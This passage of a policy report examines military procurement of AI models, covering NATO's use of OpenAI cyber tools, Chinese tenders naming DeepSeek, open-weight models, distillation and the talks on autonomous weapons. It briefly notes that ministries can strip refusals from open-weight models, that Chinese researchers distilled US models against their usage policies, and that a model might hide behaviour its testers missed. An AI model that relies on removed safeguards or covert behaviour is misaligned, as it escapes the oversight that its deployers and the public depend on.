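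One reason the MoD gave for staying with Palantir was that its systems can work with the Palantir software NATO and allies use. Each ally that buys from Palantir therefore makes it more convenient for the next to do the same, and harder for any one ally to leave on its own.

NCIA also gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The models review software, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both input and output. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly two million long novels. People don't read all of this text, and a program looking for software flaws may process the same files hundreds of times.

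OpenAI did not say what NATO pays. At $1 per million tokens, the busiest month would cost $300,000, and at $10 it would cost $3 million. Dylan Browne, who runs NCIA, said studying these costs would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions", according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). NATO apparently does not consider its choice of supplier final.

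OpenAI sets many of the limits on how NATO uses its models. NATO gets the models through Daybreak, an OpenAI programme for vetted defenders doing authorised work. That permits much less than the "any lawful use" that DOD demands of its suppliers. OpenAI also says it is committed to NATO's principles for responsible AI, but it is unclear whether a contract makes those principles binding.

Some of the best evidence that such models are useful comes from the European Union. Its cyber agency and its cyber emergency team used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them. That means few false alarms, but it does not show how many flaws the models missed.

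### What Chinese military tenders show

China's military publishes many of its requests for AI so that commercial firms can bid. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests the military was testing many ideas cheaply. CDAO's small first payments to the US labs served a similar purpose. But many Chinese requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excluded the newest companies.

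Later requests often name a model. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in August 2025 a Chinese military unit asked for a system using DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another unit wanted DeepSeek in a cyber training facility with "intelligent attack" functions. An earlier notice asked for models from Zhipu, a Chinese lab, to run on a military office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

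*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest suppliers, Shanxi 100 Trust, is eligible for classified projects and has defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars) for AI hardware. Like Palantir, such companies make money by fitting models into military systems, and DeepSeek itself may earn nothing from the sale.

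A tender shows what a unit wanted, but not what it received or whether the product worked. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Cheung had seen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The researchers also work in Washington, and McFaul and Bresnick use their findings to argue for limits on chip exports. The many quotations from the tenders make the military's interest in DeepSeek hard to doubt, but there is no good public measure of how much it uses the model.

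Some Chinese military writers warn that one DeepSeek model sometimes assigns targets too aggressively, and others worry that an open model is easier for an enemy to study and manipulate. They recommend testing and human control, as their American counterparts do. It is unclear whether the military has turned that advice into binding rules.

### Depending on another country's company

A government with no frontier lab of its own has less power over its supplier than DOD has. DOD could threaten to exclude Anthropic from the whole US defence industry, but Britain could make no comparable threat to an American lab, since losing the MoD's business would cost the lab little.

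The limits the labs negotiated with DOD also offer foreigners little protection. OpenAI's March 2026 terms bar deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance likewise covered Americans. Those clauses would not stop DOD from buying location data on everyone in Portsmouth, where the British navy has a base, and using a model to analyse it. The MoD would have to negotiate its own terms to protect British residents from British surveillance, and it could do little about what DOD does with the same model.

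US export rules add another risk. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for many exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. A ministry that signs a three-year agreement cannot know what the rules will be in the third year. If an American company hosts the model in its cloud, a new restriction could end access immediately. A copy already installed on the ministry's machines would keep working but might never get another update.

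A dispute inside the United States could have the same effect. DOD's exclusion of Anthropic did not bind foreign governments, but an integrator that sells the same software to DOD and its allies might remove a banned model for all of them to avoid maintaining two versions. There is no public evidence that this happened to an ally in 2026. A second model, already installed and tested, would protect the MoD if it did happen.

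### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model avoids several of these problems. The ministry downloads the model's weights, checks the file and copies it to servers with no internet connection. Its engineers can then train the model further on military documents and remove many of its refusals. The developer never sees the ministry's questions or the model's answers, and cannot switch the model off.

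Anthropic had about as little control over the daily use of DOD's installed copies of Claude as the maker of an open-weight model has over an army's copies. The difference is greater when a contract ends. DOD had promised to follow Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic could have declined to supply the next version of Claude. The maker of an open-weight model cannot withhold a new version from one army while publishing it for everybody else.

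An open-weight model's licence may still forbid military use, but it is very difficult to enforce. Meta's standard terms prohibited military uses of Llama, and Chinese military researchers used it anyway. The buyers least likely to misuse a model, such as ministries in democracies, would be more likely to obey its licence, because their suppliers could sue and their own lawyers would object.

A defence department that uses an open-weight model still has to pay for the hardware to run it. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so loading them takes at least two Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs at least nine even at one byte per parameter. Serving users takes more memory. Many open models also come from China, and a NATO country would have good reason to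 worry that one had hidden behaviour the country's tests had missed.

Britain is trying this option on a small scale. Its government has hired the start-up Doubleword for £2 million to help run leading models on British infrastructure. The models are open-weight, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026), although that site publishes AI-written articles that no human editor has reviewed. DOD has also included open models in its supply, through Nvidia and Reflection AI, so even the country with the most frontier labs wants some models that no lab can withdraw.

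A military can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without the company's consent through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters found more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents that described using American models this way, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). In one, a Chinese military unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries, meant to work entirely inside military networks. Researchers at a university with close links to the weapons industry also used Claude's outputs, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Usage policies and export bans can make such copying slower and less reliable, but they have not prevented it.

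### From purchases to international norms

The European Union's AI Act does not fill the gaps in these contracts, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. When Mistral sells a general-purpose model to civilians, the Act still requires documentation and, for the most capable models, safety testing. The French army may benefit from that work. But the Act does not govern whether the army may use the model to choose targets. That depends on French law, the laws of war and a contract that the public cannot read.

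International rules on autonomous weapons are also years away. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The group can also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

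The word is weaker because the convention takes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, although 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution the month before. The states with the most advanced military AI can therefore keep buying while they decide how far to limit themselves. Even a binding treaty might not cover most of what they buy from AI labs, because a model that summarises reports or suggests targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon.

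News accounts of the Geneva conference do not mention the US labs' contracts or the "any lawful use" clause, but the accounts are short, and a delegate could have cited the contracts in a speech or working paper that reporters ignored. The clause is also absent from the MoD's published notices and from the accounts of the French and NATO arrangements, though the full agreements are not public. There is therefore no good evidence that other governments have copied the American terms, but too little has been published to rule it out.

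Similar wording is weak evidence of who copied whom. Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" resembles the "appropriate human judgment" in OpenAI's principles, but the MoD was using its phrase in 2022, before any of the labs' agreements. Diplomacy may even have influenced the companies. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limiting autonomous weapons by type of target, area and length of use. OpenAI's 2026 principles require a human decision on the same three things, though the company does not credit the Red Cross.

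If American terms do spread, they will most likely spread through the companies. OpenAI's July statement on national security also lists cyber partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Germany, as Broadband Breakfast noted. A lab with customers in many countries has good reason to start each negotiation from the same draft. An ally could then get terms first written to settle an argument in Washington, or weaker ones if it has less to offer the lab.

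Purchases can also influence the talks even if nobody cites a contract. A government that has spent three years building a model into its targeting software will be reluctant to accept a treaty that bans that software. Pope Leo XIV and humanitarian groups have made a related argument that governments should act before AI weapons become too common to regulate easily. The new mandate runs until late 2028, while Britain's agreement with Palantir ends in March 2029 and France's with Mistral ends at about the end of 2028. Both governments will probably have to plan their next purchases before they know what the experts recommend.
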